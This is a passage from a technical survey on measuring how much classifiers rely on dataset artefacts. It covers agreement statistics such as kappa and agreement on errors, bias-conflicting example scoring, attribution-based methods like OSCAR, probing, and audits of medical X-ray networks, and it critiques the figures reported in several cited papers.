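The paper's text repeatedly gives the hypothesis-only accuracy as 57.7% instead of 45.80%, but only the lower figure is consistent with an agreement of 45.00%. If one model is right on 57.7% of the examples and the other on 89.1%, both must be right on at least 46.8%. With 45.80%, that minimum falls to 34.9%. An accuracy of 45.80% is far below the 67% to 69% that other researchers reached, so this biased model missed much of the artefact. Low agreement with it is therefore weak evidence that a model ignores the artefact.

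Although Mathew calls the training method a product of experts, it does not multiply the models' probabilities. It multiplies each example's loss by a weight:

weight = 1 / (c^1.5 + ε)

Here *c* is the hypothesis-only model's highest class probability and ε is a small constant. The weight does not depend on whether the hypothesis-only model is right. A bias-conflicting pair, such as a premise about an empty beach and the hypothesis "Nobody is on the beach", therefore loses as much weight as a contradiction containing "nobody". Yet the main model could learn from the bias-conflicting pair that "nobody" is unreliable.

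The published weights do not match this formula either. For confidences of 0.38 and 0.91, the weights can differ by at most a factor of 3.7, but the published values, 2.74 and 0.27, differ by a factor of 10. The experiment on different exponents is simulated, according to its caption. On 150 test pairs with negation and overlapping words, the reweighted model scored 82.7% and the standard model 78.9%, a difference of about six pairs. The study is therefore a useful example of how to correct bias agreement, but weak evidence for the training method.

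### Cohen's kappa

Cohen's kappa is the usual way to correct agreement between two raters for chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Kappa is 0 when the raters agree as often as chance predicts and 1 when they always agree. The standard version computes the expected agreement from how often each rater uses each label. If both models use the three labels equally often, the expected agreement is one third, and kappa is 0.25 for Mathew's standard model and 0.175 for the reweighted one.

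This version does not solve the problem, because it still counts agreement on correct answers as a link between the models. A perfect model would have a kappa of about 0.5 with a hypothesis-only model that is right 67% of the time. When expected agreement is calculated from the models' accuracies, the perfect model's kappa is 0, and Mathew's two models have kappas of 0.11 and 0.02.

A more general version also drops the assumption that errors are spread evenly. It computes the expected agreement separately for each correct label *y* and averages the results:

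expected agreement = Σ_y P(y) Σ_k s(k | y) × b(k | y)

P(y) is the share of examples with correct label *y*. Of these, s(k | y) is the share that the standard model labels *k*, and b(k | y) is the share that the biased model labels *k*. Both come from the models' confusion matrices, the tables of correct labels against predicted ones. The remaining assumption is that the two models' predictions are unrelated among examples with the same correct label. This assumption fails when some of those examples are harder than others, because both models tend to get the hard ones wrong.

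Kappa cannot reach 1 when the models differ in accuracy. Mathew's standard and hypothesis-only models could agree on at most 56.5% of the examples, which would give a kappa of 0.23. The observed kappa of 0.11 is about half of that maximum. Kappas from pairs with very different accuracies are therefore hard to compare.

### Agreement on the standard model's errors

When the standard model is right, the two models agree if the biased model is right too, which says little about reliance. The standard model's errors are more informative, because a model that follows the artefact should make the same mistakes as the biased model. A short calculation shows that they contain all the extra information in bias agreement:

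bias agreement = b + s − u

Here *b* is the biased model's accuracy, *s* is the share of examples on which both models give the same wrong label, and *u* is the share on which the biased model is right and the standard model is wrong. Both *s* and *u* count only examples that the standard model gets wrong.

The next table uses invented counts for 1,000 examples with three classes and a biased model that is right on 600 of them.

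| | Relies on the artefact, 90% accurate | Ignores it, 90% accurate | Relies on it partly, 70% accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 585 | 540 | 440 |
| Only the standard model right | 315 | 360 | 260 |
| Both wrong, same label | 70 | 20 | 120 |
| Only the biased model right | 15 | 60 | 160 |
| Both wrong, different labels | 15 | 20 | 20 |
| **Bias agreement** | 65.5% | 56.0% | 56.0% |
| **Agreement on the standard model's errors** | 70% | 20% | 40% |

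By chance, the biased model would match 20% of the standard model's errors. The models in the last two columns have the same overall bias agreement, but the biased model matches more than 20% of the errors for only one of them. That model's reliance on dataset artefacts doesn't show in the overall figure because its accuracy is lower.

Mathew does not report agreement on errors, but the equation limits its possible range. For the standard model, *s* is 4.05 points higher than *u*, and their sum cannot exceed the model's error rate of 10.7%. The hypothesis-only model must therefore match between 38% and 69% of the standard model's errors, compared with about 27% expected by chance. For the reweighted model, the range is 0% to 46%, which is too wide to show whether its errors follow the artefact.

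The paper also attributes 38.6% of the standard model's errors to artefacts but doesn't define the figure. If the figure were the share of matching errors, the hypothesis-only model would be right on less than 1% of the examples the standard model gets wrong, which is hard to believe.

Measuring agreement on errors requires a large test set, because an accurate model makes few errors. With 50 errors and a true agreement rate of 40%, the standard error is about 7 percentage points. Mislabelled examples also affect this measure more than they affect overall agreement, so reading a sample of the shared errors is worthwhile.

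### Agreement across NLI datasets

*PECO* (Saxon, Wang and colleagues, 2021) compared single-sentence and full-input models on ten NLI datasets. On SNLI, the hypothesis-only model was 71.6% accurate and the full model 90.6%, and the two models agreed on 70.0% of the examples. That agreement is 20 points higher than in Mathew's study, but it exceeds the expected agreement of 66.2% by 3.8 points, compared with 6 in Mathew's study.

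Four of the 17 agreement figures cannot be right, because they are lower than the models' accuracies allow. On one MNLI test set, for example, accuracies of 59.8% and 88.3% imply an agreement of at least 48.1%, but the paper reports 32.5%. The SNLI figure is not below its minimum, but the paper also states that both models were right on 71.8% of the examples they agreed on, whereas their accuracies imply at least 89%. These errors may have occurred because the two models' predictions were in different orders when the researchers compared them, which would produce an agreement of about one third.

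Saxon and colleagues conclude that full-input models use the artefacts. Part of their evidence is that the two models agreed more on datasets where the single-sentence model came closer to the full model's accuracy (a correlation of 0.69). But a more accurate single-sentence model will both agree more with the full model and come closer to its accuracy, even if the two models' errors are unrelated.

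Chance also explains a finding that the paper describes as surprising. On the hardest part of ANLI, a dataset whose writers tried to fool a model, only the hypothesis-only model classified about 21% of the examples correctly while the standard model got them wrong. The hypothesis-only model's accuracy was 48.1% and the standard model's was 49.8%, so about 24% of the examples would fall into this group if their errors were independent.

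The PECO score can help locate an artefact, but it does not measure a model's reliance on it. Saxon and colleagues give the full-input model single sentences, group its internal representations of them into 50 clusters, and compare the mix of labels in each cluster with the mix in the whole dataset. The score is 100 times the average difference, minus the smallest one. It was 14 for SNLI hypotheses and 5.4 for those in CAugNLI, a dataset in which people edited sentences to change the label.

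Another of their results suggests that the artefacts are not limited to particular English words. A hypothesis-only model trained on English MNLI data correctly labelled 55.0% of test hypotheses after human translators had translated them into 14 other languages, compared with 33.3% for guessing.

### Sorting examples without artefact labels

An auditor may also want to know which examples are bias-conflicting, so as to compare the standard model's accuracy on them with its accuracy on the rest. If no record of the artefact exists, the biased model can supply a score:

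bias-conflicting score = 1 − b_correct

Here b_correct is the probability the biased model assigns to the correct label. This is simpler than the relative-difficulty score described earlier, which also needs a second network's loss.

Memorisation spoils the score on training data, because all the scores approach zero once the network fits almost every example. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Combating Unknown Bias with Effective Bias-Conflicting Scoring and Gradient Alignment*, reduce this by training two biased networks that select data for each other. The networks have the same structure but different random starts, and they treat each example as follows:

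- If both give the correct label a probability above a chosen threshold, both train on the example.
- If neither does, both skip it.
- If only one does, it may have memorised the example, so it takes a training step in the opposite direction to unlearn it.

They then average the scores over the two networks and over all passes through the data.

The table shows how well several versions of the score recovered known bias-conflicting training examples, measured by average precision in per cent. For each bias-conflicting example, this measure takes the share of such examples among all those ranked at least as high, then averages the shares. Bias-conflicting examples made up 2% of the coloured digits and 1% of the faces, where the task was to recognise blond hair and the artefact was gender. A random ranking would therefore score about 2% on the digits and 1% on the faces.

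| Source of the score | Coloured digits | Faces |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 27.0 | 13.3 |
| Ordinary network, training stopped early | 45.6 | 47.9 |
| Ordinary network, averaged over training | 53.8 | 46.5 |
| Generalized cross-entropy | 37.0 | 27.8 |
| Generalized cross-entropy, averaged over training | 89.3 | 52.1 |
| One network trained only on confident examples, averaged | 95.0 | 61.5 |
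| Two networks, averaged | 98.8 | 67.6 |

Most of the improvement comes from averaging over training and leaving out uncertain examples. The second network adds only 3.8 points on the digits and 6.1 on the faces. An audit can avoid memorisation by scoring only examples the biased model has not trained on, but mislabelled and unusually hard examples can still get high scores.

In *Looking at Model Debiasing through the Lens of Anomaly Detection*, Pastore, Ciranni and colleagues (2024) use the biased network's internal features instead of its probabilities. They expect the bias-aligned examples of a class to have similar features because these examples share the artefact, and they expect the few bias-conflicting ones to lie outside this group. They train the biased network with generalized cross-entropy, then fit a separate anomaly detector for each class on the examples it classifies correctly.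 The detector flags the most unusual examples of the class, and the number it flags depends on how many the network misclassified.

They report F1 scores for the flagged examples. On small photographs in which each class had its own type of distortion, F1 was 0.81 when 5% of the examples were bias-conflicting, 0.80 at 2% and 0.68 at 0.5%. On faces, with age as the task and gender as the artefact, it was 0.75. On birds placed on land or water backgrounds, it was 0.70, compared with 0.42 for an earlier method that stops training early and flags the misclassified examples. These scores are not comparable with the average precisions above.

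The anomaly detectors also flag examples when there is no artefact, so a list of likely bias-conflicting examples is not evidence that an artefact exists. When Pastore and colleagues applied the method to the original, undistorted photographs and retrained the classifier using the flagged examples, its accuracy fell from 84.98% to 82.87%.

Environment inference, which Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel proposed in 2021, starts from an ordinary trained classifier instead of a separately built biased model. It then searches for a way to divide the training data so that the same features go with different labels in different groups. If the classifier recognises digits by colour, for example, one group might contain the digits whose colour matches their class and another those whose colour does not. The groups may reflect some other difference between the examples if the starting classifier does not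 rely on the artefact.

The available comparisons measure how well a model performs after training on these groups, which is only indirect evidence of how well the examples were sorted. In the results that Pastore and colleagues collected, environment inference led to 78.70% accuracy on the bias-conflicting birds and 59.20% on the bias-conflicting faces, compared with 84.31% and 60.13% for ordinary training.

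Data with two artefacts are harder still. Zhao and colleagues report results on images of digits with one colour on the left and another on the right. In the training images, the left colour matched the class 99% of the time and the right colour 95% of the time. When both colours were misleading, a model trained with environment inference classified 10.9% of the images correctly, about what guessing would give, while their own method reached 24.3%.

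### Splitting a test set by the artefact

Researchers can sort test examples without a biased model if they can measure the artefact. In *Think Twice* (2024), Mikula, Štefánik and colleagues did this for SQuAD, where the answer to each question is a phrase from a given passage. A model may favour phrases close to words from the question, so they grouped the questions by the distance between the answer and the nearest word from the question, and compared how often a model's answer was exactly right in each group. They repeated this for six other features, including the answer's length and position in the passage.

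To allow for chance, Mikula and colleagues drew 100 random samples of 800 questions from each group. They reported the gap as the lower end of the better group's range of scores minus the upper end of the worse group's, or zero if the ranges overlapped. This calculation is cautious, but they also chose each dividing line to make the gap for BERT-base as large as possible on the same questions, which tends to exaggerate the gap.

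A gap can also arise because one group of questions is harder. SQuAD has answers from several annotators for each validation question, so the researchers could compute the same gap for people. For distance, the gap was 8.6 points for BERT-base and 0.3 for the annotators, which suggests that the model relies on distance. For answer length, it was 12.5 points for BERT-base and 13.6 for the annotators. Long answers are harder to mark exactly, so without the human comparison, answer length would have wrongly looked like the model's worst artefact.

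Mikula and colleagues then tested three ways of reducing reliance, applying each to six of the features in turn. One repeated training questions from the smaller group until the groups were equal in size. The others were learned-mixin and confidence regularisation, which trains a model to be less confident on examples that are easy for a biased model. The table shows the average gap for the feature each model was supposed to stop using, and the average change in F1 on three other question-answering datasets.

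| Training of BERT-base | Average gap on SQuAD (points) | Change in F1 on other datasets (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 4.7 | – |
| Equal group sizes | 2.9 | −0.45 |
| Learned-mixin | 2.3 | −5.31 |
| Confidence regularisation | 4.6 | +2.33 |

Learned-mixin reduced the gap most but did worst on the other datasets. Confidence regularisation improved scores on those datasets but left the gap almost unchanged. When the target was distance, confidence regularisation widened the gap from 8.6 to 9.7 points, although F1 on the other datasets rose by 2.8 points on average. Reduced reliance on these features therefore doesn't explain the gains.

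The learned-mixin results also show why a gap should not be reported alone. For answer length, the gap fell from 12.5 points to 0.9, but the worse group's score rose only from 69.0% to 70.4%. Most of the change came from lower scores in the better group.

These comparisons are limited because each model was trained only once and the researchers tuned the methods on the distance feature alone. The biased models were also poor, with accuracies of 18% to 59% on the questions meant to be easy for them, and their probabilities were so extreme that the researchers had to scale them down. Learned-mixin might have looked less harmful if the biased models had been better.

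The mismatch probably arises because the datasets share artefacts. RoBERTa-large had a distance gap of 4.8 points on SQuAD when trained on SQuAD, 3.6 when trained on Natural Questions and 5.2 when trained on TriviaQA. Only training on AdversarialQA, whose writers tried to fool a model, reduced the gap substantially, to 1.7. A model that relies on distance may therefore do well on several of these datasets, so another dataset for the same task is not necessarily a shifted test set.

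## Comparing the evidence the two models use

Two models can give the same label for different reasons, which comparing their labels does not reveal. Suppose a hypothesis-only model labels a sentence pair a contradiction because the hypothesis contains the word "never". A standard model that gives the same label may also have relied on that word, or it may have compared the two sentences. Bias agreement is the same in both cases. Comparing which parts of the input the models use, or examining what information they encode internally, can help distinguish them.

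### Which words each model uses

In *Don't Discard All the Biased Instances*, Amirkhani and Pilehvar (2021) compared the words that models used to make predictions on MNLI and FEVER. They paired a standard BERT-base with one that received only the hypothesis or claim, and separately with TinyBERT, which received the full input. For each pair, they examined only the examples that both models classified correctly.

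They removed one token at a time and recorded how far the score of the correct class (before softmax) fell:

effect of a token = score with all tokens − score without that token

Removing each word in turn and measuring how far the score falls gives a list of effects for each model. The researchers compared the two lists by cosine similarity, which is 1 when the lists are proportional. Suppose removing "He", "never" and "worked" from "He never worked" lowers the biased model's score by 0.2, 3.0 and 0.3, and the standard model's by 0.3, 1.5 and 2.0. The cosine similarity is 0.68, because both models use "never" but the standard model uses "worked" more than "never".

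To decide what counts as different, they hand-labelled 250 examples for each pair of models according to whether the two had used similar evidence, then chose the similarity threshold that best matched these labels. Cosine similarity predicted the labels well, with AUCs of 0.925 to 0.974. But the labellers looked at the same token effects, so this confirms only that cosine similarity summarises the effects, not that the effects show what evidence the models use.

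On MNLI, the hypothesis-only and standard models were both right on 5,381 of 9,815 examples, and they used different evidence on 1,723 of these (32.0%). With TinyBERT as the biased model, the share was 32.4%. On FEVER, the share was about a third with the claim-only model and close to half with TinyBERT. The claim-only and hypothesis-only models differed from the standard model most often when the correct label was "supports" or "entailment". On contradictions, the standard model mostly used the same cues as the biased one.

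These shares could be too low or too high. A comparison with a hypothesis-only model covers only the words of the hypothesis, so it can miss the standard model's use of the premise. Two standard models trained from different random starts would also differ on some examples, and the study does not measure how many. Even when the standard model uses different evidence, that evidence may be another artefact, as Amirkhani and Pilehvar point out.

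They criticise the training methods described earlier, which give little weight to any example that the biased model gets confidently right. They argue that this wastes training data when the main model would have used other evidence, but they did not train a model with those examples kept in.

### Weighting examples by similarity

Modarressi, Amirkhani and Pilehvar (2023), in *Guide the Learner*, tried this two years later. Their method measures the similarity ρ between the two models' attributions during training, using gradients instead of removing words, and mixes two losses accordingly:

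loss = ρ* × product-of-experts loss + α × (1 − ρ*) × ordinary loss

ρ* = ρ^(p̂^β)

Here p̂ is the combined probability of the correct label, and α and β are settings the researcher chooses. With both set to 1 and p̂ at 0.9, a similarity of 0.95 gives the product-of-experts loss a weight of about 0.95. If the similarity is 0.3, that weight drops to 0.34 and the ordinary loss gets 0.66, so the main model can learn from the example almost as usual.

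The table shows accuracies in per cent, averaged over six runs. The biased model is TinyBERT for MNLI and a claim-only BERT-base for FEVER.

| Training of BERT-base | MNLI | HANS | FEVER | FEVER Symmetric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 84.71 | 62.85 | 85.19 | 56.51 |
| Product of experts | 81.10 | 68.04 | – | – |
| Product of experts plus a fixed share of ordinary loss | 83.34 | 66.56 | 86.09 | 65.18 |
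| Shares set by attribution similarity | 82.81 | 68.06 | 85.48 | 66.97 |

The third row is the fairest comparison, because it also mixes the two losses but does not use the attributions. Using similarity added 1.8 points on FEVER Symmetric, where individual runs typically varied by about two points, so the gain may be due to chance. On HANS it added 1.5 points and the runs varied less, but accuracy on ordinary MNLI data fell by half a point, so the method may simply have weighted the two losses differently. These results are therefore weak evidence that attribution similarity identifies the right examples to keep.

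### OSCAR: ranking the regions of an image

In medical images, the suspected artefact is often an attribute such as the patient's sex, which has no single visible mark. Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025), in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*, developed a method called OSCAR for such cases. It has six steps:

1. Take the network under audit and train two others. The attribute network predicts the attribute, for example sex. The baseline network predicts the same label as the audited one, but from training data in which the attribute and the label are roughly unrelated.
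2. Compute an attribution map for each network on each test image.
3. Divide each image into regions, average the attribution within each region, and rank the regions from 1 (most important) downwards.
4. Take the median rank of each region over all test images, which gives one ranking per network.
5. Calculate how strongly the rankings correlate.
6. Draw a map of how much each region contributes to the correlation.

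The attribute network replaces the biased model, but it predicts sex rather than the diagnosis. Its labels therefore cannot be compared with the audited network's, but its attribution maps can.

The pairwise correlation between the audited and attribute networks is hard to interpret, because any two networks may agree that the corners of the image are unimportant. OSCAR therefore also uses a partial correlation, which removes what the baseline network's ranking explains. It fits a straight line that predicts the audited network's ranks from the baseline's, does the same for the attribute network, and correlates what is left over. With *A* for the audited network, *S* for the attribute network and *B* for the baseline, this is equal to

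partial correlation = (r_AS − r_AB × r_SB) / √((1 − r_AB²) × (1 − r_SB²))

where each r is the ordinary correlation between two rankings.

Here is an invented example with five regions of a face, where the task is to recognise blond hair and the attribute is gender.

| Region | Baseline | Attribute network | Audited network X | Audited network Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hair | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Eyes | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
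| Jaw | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Clothing | 4 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Background | 5 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| **Pairwise correlation with the attribute network** | 0.6 | – | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| **Partial correlation** | – | – | 0.84 | −0.11 |

Network Y has a pairwise correlation of 0.5 with the attribute network, but the partial correlation is close to zero because the baseline's ranking explains the similarity. For network X, the partial correlation stays high, and 83% of it comes from the jaw, which both X and the attribute network rank higher than the baseline's ranking predicts.

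Achara and colleagues tested OSCAR on photographs of celebrities (CelebA), chest X-rays (CheXpert) and brain scans from an Alzheimer's study (ADNI). They made the audited networks rely on the attribute by skewing the networks' training data. For instance, the 10,000 X-rays used for training included 4,975 of women with fluid around the lungs and 4,975 of men without it, but only 25 of women without it and 25 of men with it. They used Grad-CAM, an attribution method that finds where a network's last convolutional features supported its prediction.

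| Dataset | Task | Attribute | Partial correlation, ResNet50 | Partial correlation, InceptionV3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Blond hair | Gender | 0.96–0.97 | 0.85–0.86 |
| CheXpert | Fluid around the lungs | Sex | 0.90–0.92 | 0.76–0.80 |
| ADNI | Alzheimer's disease | Sex | 0.89 | – |

The ranges cover different ways of dividing the image. The correlations were also stable when the team retrained the networks from different random starts. When the team gradually balanced the audited networks' training data, the partial correlation fell, as it should, approaching zero on the X-rays and becoming negative on the faces. The pairwise correlation changed much less.

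The partial correlation reflects the direction in which the audited network differs from the baseline, not how far. If the audited network's ranking were the baseline's plus a tiny fraction of the attribute network's, the partial correlation would be exactly 1. A network with a value of 0.96 therefore does not necessarily rely on gender more heavily than a network with 0.76.

This also makes the measure unstable when the audited and baseline networks are similar. In the example, Y differs from the baseline only by a swap of clothing and background. If Y had swapped the eyes and jaw, its partial correlation would be 0.46 instead of −0.11. Achara and colleagues take the negative values on the faces as a sign that the gender cues are concentrated in a few places. But these values come from audited networks trained on nearly balanced data, so small differences between networks may have determined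 the sign.

The significance tests are also likely to be too favourable, because they shuffle the regions as if each were independent. Grad-CAM on ResNet50 produces a map of only 7 by 7 values at this image size, and the method stretches these 49 values over many more regions in its finer divisions. Neighbouring regions therefore tend to have similar ranks in every network.

OSCAR needs attribute labels and enough balanced data to train the baseline. An auditor who has these can also measure accuracy on a balanced test set, where a low score for one group would already suggest reliance on an artefact. OSCAR also shows where the evidence the model uses is located.

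### Several patterns in one dataset

OSCAR's single ranking for a whole dataset can hide artefacts that appear in different places in different images. A follow-up by Achara, Manickam and colleagues, *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (August 2026), addressed this by calculating the partial correlations for each image separately.

Each image then has two maps. The shortcut map shows which regions make the audited network resemble the attribute network after allowing for the baseline. The task map shows which regions make the audited network resemble the baseline after allowing for the attribute network. The method finds recurring patterns in these pairs of maps and either assigns each image to one pattern or describes it as a mixture of several. The main experiments used the mixture approach, non-negative matrix factorisation, with eight patterns per dataset.

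The follow-up covered five datasets: the earlier faces and chest X-rays, birds on land or water backgrounds, tissue samples from several hospitals, and skin lesions from two collections. For each dataset, the researchers trained a ResNet50 and a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches.

The patterns helped find images that the audited network misclassified. The researchers estimated each pattern's error rate on half of the test set and used these rates to rank the images in the other half. The top 20% of images contained from 31.5% (skin lesions, ResNet50) to 73.8% (birds, ResNet50) of the errors, compared with the 20% expected from a random selection. The ranking is useful for choosing images to inspect, but errors can also cluster in difficult images where no artefact is involved.

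The selection varied when the researchers retrained all three networks. Any two sets of networks shared 26% to 53% of the selected images, compared with 20% expected by chance. When the researchers kept the audited network fixed and retrained only one of the other two, the average maps hardly changed, with cosine similarities of 0.94 to 1.00 between matched patterns. These high similarities are limited evidence of stability, because the maps contain no negative values and averages of such maps tend to be similar by this measure anyway.

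Retraining the attribute network made little difference to the share of errors found, but retraining the baseline reduced it in seven of the ten combinations of dataset and network. The share fell from 53.9% to 38.5% for the tissue samples with ResNet50, and from 58.9% to 46.5% for the X-rays with the transformer. An auditor should therefore repeat the analysis with several baselines, even if the maps look the same.

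### Whether attribution maps show what a model uses

All these methods depend on attributions, which can be wrong about what influenced a prediction. For example, removing a word may leave an ungrammatical sentence, which can itself change the prediction. An attribution map of an image also shows only where the evidence is. Hair can indicate both hair colour and gender, so two networks can use the same region for different reasons.

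Achara and colleagues concede that OSCAR depends on the quality of the maps. They argue, however, that averaging over regions and using ranks removes much of the noise in individual pixels, and that the correlations are stable across training runs. They also obtained similar results with layer-wise relevance propagation, a second attribution method that passes a prediction's score back through the network's layers. Grad-CAM gave more stable correlations for MobileNetV3, and layer-wise relevance propagation did for VGG16.

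Stability is necessary, but a method can produce the same wrong map every time, so a better test is to change the mapped regions and see how the predictions change. Using OSCAR's maps, the team weakened the internal features in regions linked to gender and strengthened those in regions linked to the task. For ResNet50 on the faces, accuracy in the worst-performing group rose from 20.8% to 74.8%. When they moved the map's values to the wrong places, accuracy in that group averaged only 21.1%. This is good evidence that the map had located regions that mattered to the predictions.

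The results were much weaker on the X-rays, where the artefact is probably spread over the image. ResNet50's worst-group accuracy rose only from 25.9% to 30.3%, and InceptionV3's fell from 34.6% to 33.4%.

The follow-up study tested its maps by masking parts of the image. If the shortcut regions caused the unequal performance, hiding them should have narrowed the accuracy gap between the best and worst groups. With the maps averaged over each pattern, hiding these regions narrowed the gap in only three of ten cases, and in one of those, random masks worked almost as well (narrowing it by 5.7 points, compared with 5.9 for the shortcut masks). Masking the task regions usually reduced accuracy more than random masking did, so the task maps are better supported than the shortcut maps.

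The 2026 team notes that masked images are unlike those the network trained on, so the masking tests are inconclusive. Their tests inside the networks were more successful. Weakening shortcut regions while strengthening task regions narrowed the gap in all ten cases, by 0.1 to 12.8 points. But this changes both kinds of region at once, so it does not show that the shortcut maps alone are right.

They also warn that a region with a high shortcut value is not necessarily important to the audited network, because the correlation also rises when the audited network and the attribute network both rank a region lower than the baseline predicts. This is why hair contributes positively to network X's partial correlation in the example above.

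### Information inside the model

Another approach is to look for the artefact in a model's internal representation, without an attribution map. In *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, Mendelson and Belinkov (2021) did this for models trained with several of the methods described earlier, including the product of experts and the debiased focal loss. They trained linear probes to predict from BERT's representation of a sentence pair whether the artefact was present, for example whether every word of the hypothesis also occurs in the premise. Half of the examples had the artefact.

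The main measure is compression, which is how few bits it would take to send someone the correct yes/no answers for all the examples, in batches. Sender and receiver both have BERT's representations, and they use a probe trained on the earlier batches to predict the next one. The better the predictions, the fewer bits the sender needs.

compression = bits needed without a probe / bits needed with it

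If 1,000 examples are split evenly between two possible answers, encoding the answers takes 1,000 bits without a probe. If the probe reduces this to 250 bits, the compression is 4. Unlike accuracy, compression also reflects how few examples the probe needs to learn from.

The table gives results for word overlap on MNLI, averaged over five runs. The last column is accuracy on the HANS pairs in which the two sentences share all their words but the hypothesis does not follow from the premise.

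| BERT-base | Compression | Probe accuracy | HANS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random parameters | 1.4 | 59.7% | – |
| Before training on MNLI | 1.9 | 77.4% | – |
| Standard training | 3.2 | 88.8% | 38.9% |
| Product of experts with TinyBERT | 3.6 | 90.9% | 63.5% |
| Debiased focal loss with TinyBERT | 4.8 | 93.6% | 75.3% |

Information about word overlap was easier to extract from the models that relied on it less. Compression also rose when Mendelson and Belinkov strengthened the focal loss by raising γ from 1 to 4.

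The pattern is less certain across methods. The correlation between compression and improvement on shifted test data was positive for six of the seven combinations of artefact and dataset, ranging from 0.29 to 0.76, and was −0.26 for negation words in MNLI. But each correlation is based on only six to eight models, and none would be significant at the usual 5% level by itself. On SNLI, two methods improved the HANS scores while reducing compression for word overlap.

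A probe can find information in a model's representation that does not affect the model's prediction. Suppose one number in the representation encodes whether the two input sentences contradict each other, and another encodes whether they share words. If the final layer gives the second number a weight of zero, a probe can still read it perfectly, but changing it would not change the predicted label.

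A model may need information about an artefact to avoid relying on it, for instance to recognise when shared words are likely to be misleading. It may also have learned to predict the opposite of what the artefact suggests, which can happen when the biased model is overconfident. Compression alone does not distinguish these cases.

In the OSCAR experiments, a probe could read gender from the ResNet50 trained on skewed face data with an AUC of 0.982, and from the balanced baseline with 0.972, although the skewed network did far worse on its weakest group. Only InceptionV3 on the X-rays showed a large difference (0.877 against 0.758). Removing the direction that the probe used from the networks' features hardly changed their predictions. The team suggests that the networks do not rely on a single direction of this kind.

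### The angle between task and artefact

Singh (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Shortcut Reliance in Language Models with Probe-Based Representation Entanglement*, proposes a measure meant to separate harmful information from information that is merely readable. It trains one linear probe for the task label and another for the artefact, then compares the directions they use:

entanglement = |cos(task direction, artefact direction)|

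The value is 0 when the directions are perpendicular, so moving along one doesn't affect the other probe's prediction, and 1 when they coincide.

Singh trained two small language models, Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 3 1B, on data in which 99% of the examples followed an artefact. Two of the three artefacts were in film reviews. In one, negative reviews were in capital letters and positive ones in lower case. In the other, positive reviews had the prefix "Speaker 1" and negative ones "Speaker 2". The third artefact was word overlap in MNLI. The robustness gap is accuracy on data that follow the artefact minus accuracy on data where it is absent or uninformative.

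With capital letters, entanglement at the end of training was 0.28 for Llama and 0.23 for Gemma, and the gaps were 30.2 and 37.4 points. With the speaker prefix, entanglement was below 0.01 for both models, although a probe could read the prefix almost perfectly. Singh then added a penalty on entanglement to the loss. Accuracy without the artefact rose for capital letters and word overlap but not for the speaker prefix. Singh takes this as evidence that entanglement can predict when such a penalty will help.

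There are reasons to doubt this. The penalty raised accuracy by exactly 10.0 points in all four successful cases, which the paper does not explain. The main results come from one random start. An appendix shows curves for three more, but they are labelled "illustrative" in the plots, so they may not be measurements. The probes for the film reviews had only 100 examples, while each representation has more than 1,000 dimensions, so many different directions would have fitted the examples equally well.

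Even if the figures are right, low entanglement does not rule out reliance on an artefact. The direction of the speaker prefix was almost perpendicular to that of the task, but both models clearly used the prefix. The gaps with the prefix were 14.0 points for Llama and 11.5 for Gemma, close to the 15.0 and 13.0 points for word overlap.

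## Audits of medical classifiers, text detectors and language models

Few audits of working models simply pair a biased model with a standard one. Medical researchers more often train several versions of a network that differ in how much they can learn about a suspected attribute, or compare a network with a single entry in the patient's records. Audits of text detectors come closer to this pairing, and one recent method for language models builds the biased model from the difference between two others.

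### Chest X-rays and the patient's age

Age can be a legitimate clue to disease. Under ShorT, the method in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, a network's use of age therefore counts as a shortcut only if it makes the network less fair without making it much more accurate.

The researchers tested the method on networks that detect fluid around the lungs. Each network has a shared part that extracts features from the X-ray and two outputs, one for the diagnosis and one for the patient's age. During training, the researchers multiplied the gradient from the age output by a chosen number before it reached the shared part. A positive number puts more information about age into the features, a negative one removes it, and zero gives an ordinary diagnostic network. They trained 125 networks, using 25 different numbers with five random starts for each.

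To measure how much age information the features contained, the researchers froze the features and trained a linear model to predict age from them. Using the ordinary network's features, its predictions were off by 11.9 years on average. The average error was 6.4 years for a network trained only to predict age, and 13.6 years for guessing the average age every time.

The unfairness measure is the average size of two fitted slopes, which show how the odds of a positive diagnosis change with age in patients with the disease and in those without it. A value of 0 means error rates don't rise or fall with age, and 0.02 means the odds change by about 22% per decade.

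If age is a shortcut, networks with less information about it should be fairer, so unfairness should correlate negatively with the error in predicting age. To check that the test works, the researchers also dropped some patients from the data to widen or close the age gap between those with and without fluid.

| Data | Age gap between sick and healthy | Average AUC | Correlation of age error with unfairness |
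|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.1 years | 0.882 | −0.224 |
| Gap widened | 11.2 years | 0.901 | −0.668 |
| Gap closed | About zero | 0.883 | 0.116 (not significant) |

The least fair networks had the highest AUC, so choosing by AUC would have selected them. Measuring how much age information the networks held would not have identified the unfair ones either. Among networks that could predict age to within 8.5 to 9.5 years, unfairness averaged 0.0384 with the widened gap and 0.0016 with the closed gap.

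The weak correlation on the original data is harder to trust. Removing age information also made those networks somewhat less accurate, and a network that can't detect the disease at all treats every age alike. Part of the gain in fairness may therefore come from the loss of accuracy. The researchers left out networks with an AUC below 0.8, which limits this problem but doesn't remove it.

A clearer case came from networks that detect an enlarged heart, where information about the patient's race, recorded as Black or White, had a correlation of 0.469 with unfairness. Some of these networks were fairer than the ordinary one and just as accurate, so lost accuracy can't fully explain the greater fairness.

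Their counter-example is a network that recognises skin conditions. Patients with acne were on average 18.6 years younger than the others, the network's features encoded a lot about age, and it missed acne more often in older patients. But the correlation was only −0.177 and not significant (p = 0.07), and the researchers conclude that an age shortcut is probably not the main cause. That seems too confident. The acne result is better read as undecided, because −0.177 hardly differs from the −0.224 that counted as a detection on the X-rays.

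The researchers point out that ShorT tests whether a shortcut is present, not how strong it is. None of the 125 networks is a biased model in the strict sense, since they all learn to diagnose from the image. A model that predicted fluid from age alone would show which patients' diagnoses follow their age, which these networks do not show.

### One hospital, one diagnosis

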